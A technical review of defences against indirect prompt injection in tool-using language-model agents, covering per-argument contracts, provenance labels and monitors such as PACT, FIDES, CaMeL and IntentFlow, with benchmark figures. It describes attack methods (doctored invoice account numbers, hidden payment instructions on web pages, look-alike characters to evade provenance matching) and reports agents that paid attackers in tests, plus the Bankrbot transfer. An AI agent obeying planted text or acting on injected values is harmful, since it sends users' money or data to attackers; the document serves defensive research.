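# Argument contracts and provenance labels for the tools of language-model agents: keeping untrusted documents from choosing recipients and accounts

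## How a document comes to choose a recipient or an account

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model use tools: functions that search a mailbox, open a web page, send a message, write a file or pay a bill. The user states a task in ordinary language, the model generates calls to the tools, and the program runs those calls with the user's own permissions. Much of what the model reads along the way comes from strangers, since anyone can send an email or publish a web page. Indirect prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads and meant to change what the agent does. (In direct prompt injection the attacker types into the prompt himself.)

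One family of defences checks the individual values in a tool call. Each tool has a contract that lists which sources may supply each argument, and each value has a label that records where it came from. A program called the monitor sits between the model and the tools and blocks a call when a label does not match the contract. The case for checking each value rests on how an agent produces a call.

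### From request to executed call

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, breaks an agent's work into a loop of six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It then fetches background material from a database and reasons about a plan, though some agents skip one or both of these steps. Next, the model generates a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a value for each of its arguments. The surrounding software executes the call. The result goes into the model's context, the running text from which the model generates its next output, and the loop starts again.

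Written out, a proposed call might look like this:

`send_email(recipient = "boss@company.com", body = "The page describes ...")`

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls an argument authority-bearing if a different value could change whom the call reaches, which resource it touches, or on whose authority and with what powers it runs. Recipients, accounts, file paths and shell commands are authority-bearing. A content argument, such as the body of a message, carries what the tool sends or stores. A wrong value in an authority-bearing argument makes the call harmful even when the tool is the right one.

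An ordinary program takes different inputs through separate interfaces, but an agent puts the developer's prompt, the user's request and every tool result into one context, divided only by separators that are themselves text. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to this missing isolation, since the model processes the whole context as a single sequence and untrusted text can imitate trusted text within it. When the model generates a recipient, the user's request and a stranger's web page both affect the result, and nothing in the mechanism reserves that choice for the user.

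### Two requests

Two small tasks serve as examples throughout. The first comes from *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). A user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to boss@company.com. The page contains a different address, whose owner wants the summary sent there. The page's content may influence the body of the email, because the task is to summarise it, but it should not influence the choice of recipient.

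In the second, a user asks the agent to pay an emailed invoice that contains the account number. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses a version in which an attacker controls the account number on an invoice from a supplier named Acme. On Monday, the user has the agent fetch the invoice and store its details. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before, and the agent retrieves the attacker's number from storage.

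In the first errand, the user's request contains the correct recipient, so a monitor can check the proposed recipient against it. In the second, the user never typed an account number and may not know it. The agent has to take the number from the invoice or give up, and it reads the number from a doctored invoice in the same way as from a genuine one.

### A new call, or one changed value

Planted text can do its damage by two routes, which Girrens and Wang describe as attacks on control flow and attacks on data flow.

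In a control-flow attack, the text changes which tools the agent calls or the order in which it calls them. The web page in the first example might induce the agent to search the user's mailbox for passwords and send them elsewhere, though the user asked only for a summary. Such calls don't fit the request, so a designer can guard against them without inspecting their arguments, for instance by fixing the list of permitted tools, or the whole plan, before the agent reads any outside content.

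A data-flow attack changes the data a plan uses without changing the plan. The user asks for a payment, and the agent makes one payment with the right tool, at the right time and for the right amount, but to the wrong account. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this, because the plan leaves the account number to be filled in from the invoice.

This attack needs no visible instruction in the document because the user has already given one. When told "Pay this invoice", the model looks for an account number, and the attacker only has to control which one it finds. A filter that searches documents for text addressed to a machine will find nothing suspicious in an invoice with an account number on it. Even a model that perfectly ignored commands in documents would pay the attacker. The same trick works on human bookkeepers. The attack is harder in the summary example because the user's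 address for the boss competes with the planted one. The page would probably have to give a reason to prefer the planted address, such as a notice that the boss's address has changed.

Experiments confirm that checks on tools alone do little against changed values. Ameur and colleagues built a synthetic set of 200 attacks, each of which corrupts one argument of a call. A list of permitted tools stopped none of them, and neither did a check that the tool matched the action the user had requested. This result follows almost from the set's construction, since every attack changes an argument and nothing else, but it does show the limit of both defences. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an older result that supports the same conclusion in a more varied setting. Having the model choose the tools it needed before it saw any outside data lowered the share of successful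 attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%, but in 17% of the test cases the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attacker's.

### Taint, integrity and sinks

Computer security had terms for this problem long before language models. Taint tracking marks data from an untrusted source and keeps the mark when a program copies the data or combines it with other data. The tracker intervenes when marked data reaches a sensitive sink, a place where it could do harm, such as a database query or a shell command. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper on the lattice model of secure information flow as a foundation of this work for agents too. It also notes that different research communities call a retrieved passage evidence, context or a taint source.

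In a lattice model every value belongs to a security class, the classes stand in an order, and information may flow only where the order allows. The confidentiality version keeps secrets from reaching people without clearance. The version that matters most here concerns integrity, meaning how far one can trust a value, and its classical rule comes from Biba: data of low integrity must not influence an action that requires high integrity. Write I(v) for the integrity of a value v. If the agent combines two values, the result gets the lower of their two classes,

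I(v₁ combined with v₂) = min(I(v₁), I(v₂)),

and a value may enter a sink s only if I(v) ≥ I(s). (The minimum suffices when the classes form a single chain from least to most trusted. A general lattice has classes that cannot be ranked against each other, and there the result takes the highest class that lies below both.)

Suppose that text from the user ranks above text from the web, and that the recipient of an email is a sink requiring at least the user's level. The address boss@company.com then passes and the address from the web page fails, as they should. With the invoice, the rule blocks both the doctored account number and the genuine one, since both come from an email. This prevents the theft, but it also stops the agent from paying the invoice.

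A second difficulty is tracking where each value came from. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one assignment to the next. A language model generates each value from its entire context, and nobody can tell from the outside which passage a given address came from. On a strict interpretation, everything the model generates after opening a web page depends on that page, even a recipient the user typed. A working scheme needs a more precise way to assign origins.

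### What the attacker controls

In this threat model, the attacker can write web pages, emails, shared files, and anything else a tool may return. He does not control the runtime (the software that executes calls, including the monitor), the contracts, or the user's request. Fan and colleagues make the same assumptions for their monitor, PACT. Ameur and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, including the labels and the role of each argument, and may disguise the values he plants.

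The model counts as untrusted because planted text can steer it, even if the model itself is not malicious. The monitor therefore treats every call the model proposes as possibly the attacker's. This is a sensible choice because the protection then does not depend on how well a particular model resists injection. It still requires the monitor, the contracts and the labels to be correct.

Because the monitor trusts the user's request, it will accept a wrong account number if someone deceives the user into typing it. PACT also does not address attacks on the choice of tool, in which the model calls a dangerous tool with values that all come from trusted sources, or harmful text inside a permitted content argument. Published threat models differ somewhat. Girrens and Wang allow the attacker to run some of the tools and so to forge their names and descriptions, which is a separate problem.

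### Reported cases

Attackers have begun to plant such text on the open web. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten planted texts that the security firm Forcepoint found. One contained a payment link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and the steps to complete the transaction. The report does not identify any victims.

In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a similar discovery by Zscaler, another security firm. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* gives the details. One site posed as the download page of a Python library. Text hidden from human visitors told agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars, into the attacker's wallet. The wallet had received some payments, though none of that amount.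 Zscaler then tested an agent with browsing and payment tools on the page in a sandbox, using 26 models. The agent made the payment with four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

The one reported loss occurred in May 2026, according to *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, an article in Attack of the Fanboy, a minor outlet relaying another site's account. Someone asked the chatbot Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass the result to Bankrbot, a second AI system with access to cryptocurrency wallets. The decoded text was a transfer order, and Bankrbot reportedly moved tokens worth about $200,000 to an address in it. The attacker had first sent Grok's wallet a digital token that widened its permissions. The outlet places the exploit between direct and indirect injection, which seems right. The attacker made the request to Grok himself,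 which violates the assumption that the user's request is trustworthy. For Bankrbot, the case is closer to the pattern discussed here, since text that Grok merely relayed determined where the tokens went.

The evidence that a document can quietly change the account in a payment the user requested comes from demonstrations and benchmarks. None of these reports describes such an attack.

### AgentDojo and its two measures

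Most of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four working environments, each with tools, realistic dummy data and a state that changes as the agent acts. Each environment has user tasks, which are harmless requests, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. The benchmark places the attacker's goal in text that an outsider could plausibly have written, such as the body of an email, and that the agent will come across while doing the user's task. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which yields 629 pairs in the original version.

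| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

After each run, a small program inspects the state to check whether the email was sent or the money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

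The benchmark measures attack success rate, the share of attacked test tasks in which the attacker's goal is reached, and utility, the share of harmless test tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. It also records how many user tasks the agent completes under attack. Neither of the first two figures means much without the other. In the 2024 tests, Command R+ had an attack success rate below 1% but completed only about a quarter of the harmless tasks, while GPT-4o completed 69% and had an attack success rate of 48%. Weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. Those models are long out of date, but a defence can still achieve a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything.

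The attack success rate also means different things in different papers. Ameur and colleagues count an attack as successful when the corrupted call executes, and in most of their tests they give the monitor a fixed call to judge. Their rate therefore measures the monitor alone, whereas AgentDojo's measures the model and its defence together.

The benchmark is still in use; *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models on it. Its contents have changed, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations of tasks, and *agentdojo inspect*, a fork in the US government's data catalogue, drops some poor tasks and adds new attacks.

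AgentDojo is an imperfect test of changed values because each attacker's goal is written as an instruction to the agent. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether planted commands succeed, and its usual attacks don't include an invoice that merely carries the wrong number. Its harmless tasks are more helpful. One asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and another asks it to invite a colleague to Slack at the email address given on her website. In both, a document rightly supplies an authority-bearing value, so a defence that rejects all such values will lose utility. Wang, Li and colleagues find that such tasks are scarce in benchmarks generally. They report that most existing tests specify the whole task in the prompt, which makes defences that shut out what the agent reads look better than they are.

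## Writing a contract for each argument and checking calls against it

A document has to supply the account number in the invoice example but must not choose the recipient in the summary example. Contracts can handle both cases because they set a separate rule for each argument of each tool. Fan and colleagues' monitor, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), has a detailed contract format, most of which would carry over to other schemes.

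### The fields of a contract

For a tool t with k arguments, PACT's contract has three parts:

C(t) = (ℓ, {a₁, ..., aₖ}, o)

Here ℓ is the level of precision, from L0 to L3, at which the monitor checks the tool, and o states which label the tool's own results will carry. The entries a₁ to aₖ describe the arguments, and each entry has six fields:

aᵢ = (nameᵢ, roleᵢ, mᵢ, Fᵢ, Rᵢ, Dᵢ)

The role describes what the argument does in the call, and m is the minimum trust its value must have. F is the set of forbidden origins, sources that must not have contributed to the value. R lists obligations, conditions that must hold before the monitor accepts the argument. D lists trusted procedures that can excuse a failed condition by issuing a certificate. A later section covers these procedures and their certificates.

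Trust comes in four levels:

TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL

The TRUSTED label is for constants that the framework generates, and USER is for what the user typed. TOOL_OUTPUT is for structured results from internal tools, and EXTERNAL is for web pages, emails, retrieved files and answers from outside services.

The minimum trust level and forbidden origins fields rule out different values. Suppose an internal tool reformats text from a web page. The tool's contract may assign the result the level TOOL_OUTPUT, while the record of the result's sources still includes the web page. A contract for a tool that changes a server's configuration could accept TOOL_OUTPUT and still forbid anything that ever came from the web.

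The role mostly determines the other fields. PACT has six roles, each with a default:

| Role | What the argument does | Typical names | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| target | Decides where the call goes | recipient, url, path, attendee, account | USER |
| command | Is something the tool executes | command, a query that changes data | TRUSTED or USER, depending on the tool |
| credential | Grants access | password, token, api_key | TRUSTED |
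| content | Is what the tool sends or stores | body, summary, report | EXTERNAL |
| selector | Picks out an object | id, filter | Set for each tool |
| control | Changes how the tool behaves | mode, overwrite, dry_run | A cautious default |

Targets, commands and credentials are authority-bearing. Selectors and control flags can also be authority-bearing, depending on the tool, and most of the hard cases below involve them.

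### The check, run on the summary example

The monitor acts just before a tool runs. Every value v carries a label with three components: the set O(v) of sources that contributed to it, its trust level τ(v), and a set B(v) of obligations still open on it. (How the label gets there is the subject of the next section.) For each argument the monitor tests three conditions:

1. The value is trusted enough: τ(v) ≥ m.
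2. No forbidden source contributed to it: O(v) and F have no element in common.
3. Every obligation, whether it belongs to the value or to the argument, has been met: B(v) ∪ R ⊆ Discharged.

The monitor blocks the whole call if any argument fails any condition, unless the contract is at level L3 and a valid certificate covers the failure. If the monitor allows the call, the tool runs and its results get the labels specified by o. In 100,000 trial checks, 99% took less than 272 microseconds. The monitor's decision doesn't depend on whether a value looks malicious, so an attacker gains nothing by wording text more innocently.

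In the summary example, the contract for the email tool gives the recipient the role of target, with a minimum of USER, and the body the role of content, with a minimum of EXTERNAL. It needs no forbidden origins or obligations. The body comes from the page in both the harmless and the attacked run, but the recipient comes from the user's request in the harmless run and from the page in the attacked one.

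| | Recipient | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract requires at least | USER | EXTERNAL | |
| Harmless run | USER | EXTERNAL | Allow |
| Attacked run | EXTERNAL | EXTERNAL | Block |

### Why a single threshold fails

A whole-call monitor applies one trust threshold to an entire call. As Fan and colleagues define it, the monitor labels each tool High or Low and blocks a call to a High tool if any argument falls below the threshold. They prove that no such monitor can handle both runs in the table correctly.

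The proof is short. Whether any argument falls below the threshold depends only on the least trusted argument. In the harmless run, that level is

min(USER, EXTERNAL) = EXTERNAL,

and in the attacked run it is

min(EXTERNAL, EXTERNAL) = EXTERNAL.

Both runs have the same tool and the same minimum, so the monitor must make the same decision for both. If it blocks them, the user's summary isn't sent, and if it allows them, the summary goes to the attacker. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the runs differ only in which argument the page supplied, and the monitor has discarded that information. The per-argument contract keeps it, so checking calls against the contract gives the right decision in both runs.

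The theorem shows only that such cases exist. They arise only when the harmless call mixes trusted and untrusted values. If the user had dictated the body, the minimum in the harmless run would have been USER, and a whole-call monitor with its threshold at USER would have been enough. A designer can also avoid the problem by replacing the general email tool with one that takes only a body and sends only to the boss. That amounts to building a per-argument rule into the tool, and it becomes impractical when there are many recipients.

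### Are FIDES and CaMeL whole-call systems?

Fan and colleagues use this result to criticise two earlier defences, FIDES and CaMeL. They accept that both systems track untrusted influence, but say that both apply their policies to the tool call as a whole. Other papers, including the one that introduced FIDES, contradict the second claim.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which gives each proposed call one label for the decision to make it and a separate label for every argument. In one of the paper's examples, a tool takes a recipient and a message, and a policy can require a trusted recipient while letting the message depend on a web search. This is the rule the summary example needs, and it appeared a year before PACT.

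Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper from largely the same group, write the idea out formally. A policy for a tool f consists of one bound π_f for the decision to call it and a bound πᵢ for each argument. If the decision has label λ and the arguments have labels λ₁ to λₙ, the call passes only if

λ ⊑ π_f and λᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i.

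(Their order runs from trusted up to untrusted, so ⊑ here means "at least as trusted as".) A whole-call monitor is the special case in which all the bounds are equal.

One of the example policies that Costa and colleagues give combines the labels of the call and all its arguments and requires the result to be trusted, so it is a whole-call rule in the theorem's sense. For their AgentDojo tests, they changed the policy to check only the label of the decision to make the call and ignore the arguments' labels. They applied this version to tools that include `send_money`.

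That policy would not stop the invoice theft from the previous section. FIDES keeps untrusted tool results in variables, so the planning model sees a variable's name but not its content. The planning model can use a quarantined model (a language model without tools that reads untrusted text and returns only values of a fixed form) to extract the account number from the email into another variable, then pass that variable to `send_money`. Its decision to pay counts as trusted because it has read nothing untrusted, so the money goes to whatever account the invoice lists. FIDES stopped every genuine injection in AgentDojo under its policies, but AgentDojo's attacks are mostly planted commands and would not reveal this gap. FIDES can express a per-argument policy that would close the gap, but Kolluri and colleagues kept the earlier policies for their own AgentDojo tests.

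Three papers describe CaMeL as tracking individual values. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL runs the agent's plan in a custom Python interpreter, which tracks where each value came from and what it depends on, and enforces policies at tool calls. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the output of every function call carries a record of its sources and of who may read it. *CaMeLoT* builds on these records to derive statements about single arguments, such as whether the recipient of an email is tainted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) quotes CaMeL's description of its labels as "tags assigned to each individual value" and models an email policy that uses them. That policy requires a trusted subject and body but lets an untrusted email supply the recipient. This is the reverse of what the summary example needs, so a policy with rules for each argument can still protect the wrong one.

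Ameur and colleagues also disagree with PACT's description. Their comparison of defences lists CaMeL as working at the value level, FIDES at the planner level and PACT at the argument level.

So the claim is wrong about what FIDES can express, and very probably wrong about CaMeL. It is more accurate for the policies FIDES was tested with, which did not check arguments one by one. In PACT's controlled tests, Fan and colleagues ran their own reimplementations of the two systems, built to represent whole-call enforcement. The gap between PACT and those versions therefore measures the difference between two kinds of policy, and gives little evidence of what the original systems could do with a better policy.

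Kolluri and colleagues define a policy that applies to each argument "that needs to be trusted", but they leave the policy's author to work out which arguments those are. PACT's own contribution is a set of roles that identifies them by default.

### A contract for a payment tool

The defaults run out quickly on a real tool. Take a tool for bank payments:

`pay(account, amount, date, memo)`

PACT's rules treat an account as a target. They don't cover amounts or payment dates, and neither fits any of the six roles very well. The following contract is one reasonable way to handle them.

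| Argument | Role | Minimum trust | Forbidden origins | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| account | target | USER | Web pages, emails, retrieved files | None |
| amount | control | EXTERNAL | None | Within a limit the user has set, or confirmed by the user |
| date | control | EXTERNAL | None | Between today and 60 days from now |
| memo | content | EXTERNAL | None | None, but see below |

Only the account entry is straightforward. It blocks payment of the doctored invoice. Like any strict rule, it also blocks payment of the genuine one, unless the agent can get the account number from a more trustworthy source than the email.

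Under the definition, the amount isn't authority-bearing, because changing it doesn't change whom the call reaches or what it executes. But changing an invoice from $980 to $9,800 is plainly a successful attack. Only the payee gains from a wrong amount, and the contract's entry for the account already prevents payments to strangers. A supplier could still overcharge, someone could tamper with a supplier's invoice out of malice, or the invoice could contain a misprint. These risks are real, but smaller than the risk that a stranger collects the money.

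A limit on the amount seems better than requiring USER for it too. If USER were required, the agent could pay a bill only if the user typed the sum, which defeats the purpose of handing over the invoice. With a limit, the invoice may set amounts below it, and the user has to confirm amounts above it. The limit should apply to a running total as well as to single payments, since otherwise ten invoices for $980 could get $9,800 paid without confirmation. PACT's basic check doesn't track totals, so the procedure that discharges the obligation would have to do so.

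An attacker can do less damage with dates, but might still bring a payment forward to overdraw the account or delay it until a late fee falls due. Ameur and colleagues class the date of a calendar event as content, which seems reasonable for a meeting. For a payment, restricting the date to a permitted range adds almost no burden and prevents the worst cases.

For most payees the memo is only content, but a power company or tax office often collects everyone's payments in one account and uses the reference in the memo to tell customers apart. An attacker who changes the reference can make the victim pay the attacker's electricity bill. The account is correct and the amount may be too, so the monitor doesn't flag the payment. For these payees the memo determines whose bill is paid, so the contract should treat it as a target. An argument's role can therefore depend on another argument's value,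 and PACT's format has no field for this dependence. The simplest fix is a separate tool for paying bills by reference.

### Names that mean different things in different tools

PACT drafts its contracts from the names, types and descriptions in a tool's schema, the machine-readable definition that the model uses to call the tool. The same argument name can play different roles in different tools. A `query` is close to content when sent to a search engine, but it is a command when sent to a database, because it can delete records there. A `filter` may be a selector or just text. Fan and colleagues therefore write a contract for each tool instead of using one list of names for all of them. When a query might change data, PACT treats it as a command and blocks untrusted values, which sometimes blocks harmless work.

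IntentFlow, a monitor by Ameur and colleagues, treats a database query written in SQL as a selector. It parses the query and rejects statements that change data or contain a second query. In their tests, 24 of 34 attacks on SQL queries got through without the parser, and none got through with it. The approach works because SQL has a grammar that a program can check, so it would not help with a free-text query. A parser alone would also miss a well-formed query that looks up the wrong customer.

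PACT treats a `path` as a target whenever the tool operates on files. This is clearly right for writing, since a file in the wrong place can overwrite a configuration or run at the next start-up. It is also right for reading if the file's contents then go somewhere else. Similarly, Ameur and colleagues class an email attachment as authority-bearing, even though it looks like content because it is part of what the agent sends, since its name determines which of the user's files leaves the machine.

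An `id` may be a harmless selector, or it may be critical, as when it determines which message gets deleted. PACT keeps the origin of the tool that produced the identifier, so an id from the user's own calendar is trusted more than one that appeared in the text of an email.

### Narrower types

Much of this difficulty comes from arguments that accept any string. If an argument can take only a few values, an untrusted document can do less harm through it, so the contract can be more lenient.

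FIDES builds this into its labels. Costa and colleagues pair each security label with a type and order the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email carries only one bit of information, so a policy may accept it in a call where it would refuse a string from the same email. An enumeration, such as a choice between scheduling a meeting and forwarding a message, lies in between. This mechanism was left out of the AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks there didn't need it, so those tests don't measure how much it helps.

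The ordering measures information, and less information doesn't always mean less harm. A single bit can answer "Should I pay this invoice?", so the designer has to consider what the worst permitted value would do. The options must also come from a trusted source, because a list taken from the attacker's email gives no protection.

For payments, the natural enumeration is a register of payees. The user or the accounts department enters each supplier's account number once, and the tool then accepts a register entry instead of an account number. If the user asks the agent to pay Acme's invoice, the agent looks up Acme and pays the account on file, not the doctored number in the email. Even if the supplier's name also comes from the email, the attacker can only choose which existing payee gets the money. With 40 payees, that choice gives him about five bits of influence, and it helps him only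 if he is one of the 40. To allow supplier names from email, the contract would lower the account's minimum trust to EXTERNAL, drop the forbidden origins, and add an obligation that the value be an entry in the register.

Registers have drawbacks. The agent can't pay a new supplier until somebody adds it, and a fraudster will now try to get his own account number into the register, perhaps with a letter announcing new bank details. Someone also has to keep the entries correct. IntentFlow relies on a hand-made register of 11 network addresses and 46 aliases. When Ameur and colleagues replayed 20 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo, the monitor blocked five because the register matched an alias to a different address from the one in the task.

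An opaque handle is a stricter version of the same idea. The monitor issues a random token for each register entry and swaps it for the real account number just before the call. The model can copy a token but can't make up a valid one, and an attacker can't put one in a document because he has never seen it. An ordinary identifier such as "payee 7" is weaker because anyone can write it in an email. But a handle only proves that some tool returned the object, so a mailbox search can still return a valid handle for an attacker's message.

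### What finer contracts buy

Comparing PACT's four levels measures how much this detail helps. At L0, the monitor treats the call as one unit and blocks it if any argument ranks below TRUSTED, which includes values the user typed. L1 applies a single threshold to all arguments of a tool. L2 checks each argument according to its role, as in the examples above, and L3 adds certificates.

Fan and colleagues compared the levels by giving the monitor correct ("oracle") labels, which it would have to infer in real use. Utility was 8.3% at L0, 58.3% at L1, and 100% at both L2 and L3, while every level blocked all the attacks. These percentages match 1, 7 and 12 tasks out of 12, so the test may have been very small. With correct labels and roles, security could hardly have fallen at the finer levels, because their definition counts a finer contract as a safe refinement only if it still forbids every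 dangerous binding that the coarser one forbade.

In a separate test, the monitor ran on AgentDojo with labels it had inferred itself. The purpose was to find out whether the roles matter, or whether it is enough to check each argument on its own against one uniform threshold.

| Rule | Utility | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Every argument needs at least USER | 14.4% | 100% |
| Every argument may be EXTERNAL | 18.6% | 92.6% |
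| Requirement depends on role | 18.6% | 96.3% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that roles are necessary, but these figures support that only weakly. Their AgentDojo runs used 97 harmless tasks and 27 attacks. On those totals, roles completed four more tasks than the strict threshold but let through one attack that it stopped, and they stopped one more attack than the lenient threshold. The utility figure also matches their result for the weakest of their five models, which completed only 20.6% of the tasks with no defence, so there was little utility for roles to recover.

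Removing roles had a much larger effect in their controlled scenarios, where it cut utility from 100% to 40% and left security at 100%. They built those scenarios around calls that mix trusted and untrusted values, so the result confirms the logic of the separation proof but doesn't measure how common such calls are.

### What happens when a role is wrong

All the results obtained with correct roles depend on someone assigning those roles correctly. An agent may have dozens of tools from different suppliers, so developers may want to automate the assignment. PACT's automatic procedure applies fixed rules to clear cases and assigns ambiguous ones cautiously. It got 87.1% of the roles right on 20 real tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

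That figure doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. A monitor that mistakes a message body for a target blocks harmless emails and users complain, but one that mistakes a recipient for content lets anyone choose the recipient. Ameur and colleagues report a more useful figure, the share of authority-bearing arguments that their method missed. When they tried to infer the roles of 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, that share was 25.9%, and each miss exempts an argument from the strict check. They declared the roles by hand in their main experiments, so their published attack success rates don't reflect these misses.

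Fan and colleagues measured the effects of wrong roles by introducing errors into correct contracts. PACT's additional safety policies, which catch some of these errors, ran throughout.

| Error introduced | Utility | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of roles changed at random | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 20% of roles changed at random | 91.0% | 90.5% |
| 50% of roles changed at random | 72.0% | 88.0% |
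| Every target labelled as content | 100% | 40% |
| Every content argument labelled as a target | 40% | 100% |

The table suggests that if errors were random, the monitor would still block more than 90% of attacks at PACT's measured error rate of about 13%. Real errors are unlikely to be random, though. A program that misreads an argument called `destination_ref` will misread it in every tool that uses the name. An attacker who knows that one payment tool has its account marked as content will concentrate on that tool, so the average over all tools will overstate that tool's protection.

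When every target is labelled as content, all the harmless tasks still succeed, but so do 60% of the attacks. A team that tested its contracts only on ordinary work would miss these failures. Contracts therefore need tests that attempt to fill each authority-bearing argument from an untrusted document.

Given these numbers, inferred roles look good enough for a first draft but not for unattended use with a payment tool. Checking them by hand need not take long. In a week-long trial by Fan and colleagues, setting up contracts for 15 tools took 75 minutes, or five minutes a tool. When the reviewer can't decide on a role, it is safer to label the argument a target, because users will notice and report a needless block.

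## Labelling where each value came from

So far, each value has reached the monitor with its label already attached. In practice, the system around the model has to work out whether an address such as boss@company.com came from the user's request or from the web page.

Costa and colleagues describe a basic planner (the part of an agent that uses the model to choose the next step) that follows the strict rule mentioned earlier, treating every generated value as dependent on the whole context. It keeps one label for the whole conversation, lowers it whenever a tool returns something less trusted, and copies it to the next call and each of that call's arguments. Once the agent has opened the web page, the boss's address gets the same low label as the attacker's, so the contract blocks both runs of the summary example. Information-flow researchers have long called this label creep. Zhong, Chen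 and colleagues (2025) argue in *RTBAS* that it is worse in agents because any part of the history could in theory affect the next call.

In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks, enforcing policies on these labels cut the basic planner's utility from 75% to 37% in the Workspace environment, from 99% to 38% in Banking and from 93% to 20% in Slack. Only Travel avoided such a drop, because most of its tools may run in an untrusted context. A usable scheme has to show that some values don't depend on the untrusted text. It can infer each value's origin after the model has produced the value, or control what the model reads so that the origin is known in advance.

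### Inferring the origin afterwards

PACT infers. When the model proposes a call, a component called the resolver takes each argument through these steps and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user typed or a trusted constant, it gets that source's label.
2. If it exactly matches a field or identifier in an earlier tool result, it gets that result's label.
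3. If it is clearly a transformation of known values, it gets their combined label.
4. If its origin is still unclear and the argument is authority-bearing, it gets a low-trust label.
5. Otherwise a language model classifies it, and the resolver uses the cautious label if the classifier's confidence is low.

In the summary example, boss@company.com matches the request at step 1 and the attacker's address matches the web page at step 2. Matching values this way requires no change to the agent, since the resolver needs only the proposed call and a record of what the agent has read.

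IntentFlow, a system by Ameur and colleagues, uses more elaborate matching. An attacker can write an address with look-alike letters from another alphabet, invisible characters or percent codes so that a plain search misses it. IntentFlow first converts these to a standard form. It then searches the request and the documents with the Aho-Corasick algorithm, which finds many strings in a single pass over a text, and uses a similarity measure if there is no exact match. It traces the items of a list separately and gives the list the label of its least trusted item. An audit found that an earlier version compared each list as one string and so let through an attacker's address appended to a legitimate list.

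Their results don't show how well this tracing would work in real use, because the benchmark told the monitor which documents were injected. After finding the document that contains a value, a deployed system would also have to decide how far to trust that document.

String matching fails when the model rewrites a value. The user may write "the fifth of next month" where the tool needs a date, or "my boss" where it needs an address, so the value the model supplies doesn't match the request. If the argument is authority-bearing, PACT's resolver then assigns low trust and the monitor blocks a harmless call. IntentFlow reduces these errors with a hand-made directory of aliases, which maps "my manager" to an address. Under PACT's rule, paraphrase doesn't help an attacker much, because if a malicious page spells out an address in words and the model assembles it, the result matches no trusted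 source and stays at low trust. The low-trust default only works if it covers every authority-bearing argument. A recipient wrongly labelled as content in its contract would go to the classifier instead.

Values that occur in two sources are more dangerous. Both systems search the user's request first, and IntentFlow labels a value as the user's if it appears anywhere in the request, even if an injected document also contains it. Suppose the user writes, "Summarise the complaint from jo@rival.com and send it to my boss", and the complaint asks for the summary to go to jo@rival.com. The address passes as the user's choice of recipient because it is in the request, though the user mentioned it only to identify the complaint. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with file paths that the request names as sources. They also note that a fragment such as ager@company.com passes because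 it is part of an address the user typed. Short values are more dangerous still, since an identifier like "7" may occur by chance in many of the documents the agent reads.

Searching the documents first would not solve this, because the attacker could then copy the boss's real address into his page and get the legitimate email blocked. A text search can find where a value could have come from, but it can't determine which of those places led the model to choose it.

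Fan and colleagues tested PACT's inference on 20 real tools and found it 77.4% correct. If that rate applied independently to each argument, a call with three arguments would have all its labels right about 46% of the time (0.774³). The figure also doesn't separate labels that are too low, which cause needless blocks, from labels that are too high, which let attacks through. In their error analysis, the most important remaining failure was giving a tool's output too much trust. The contract can't correct for this, because a high label satisfies it even when the label is wrong.

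### Asking the model for its sources

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds fields to each tool's schema, which the model must fill in with the sources of every argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs. It uses the model's entries to build a provenance graph, which links each call to the request and to the earlier calls that supplied its values.

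A model under attack can report false sources, so Agent-Sentry compares each value with the text of all earlier untrusted results. This catches a value that the model attributes to the user but that appears in a stranger's email. Sequeira and colleagues concede that such checks reduce the dependence on self-reports without removing it. The comparison can miss a derived value, because matching text may not appear in any earlier result.

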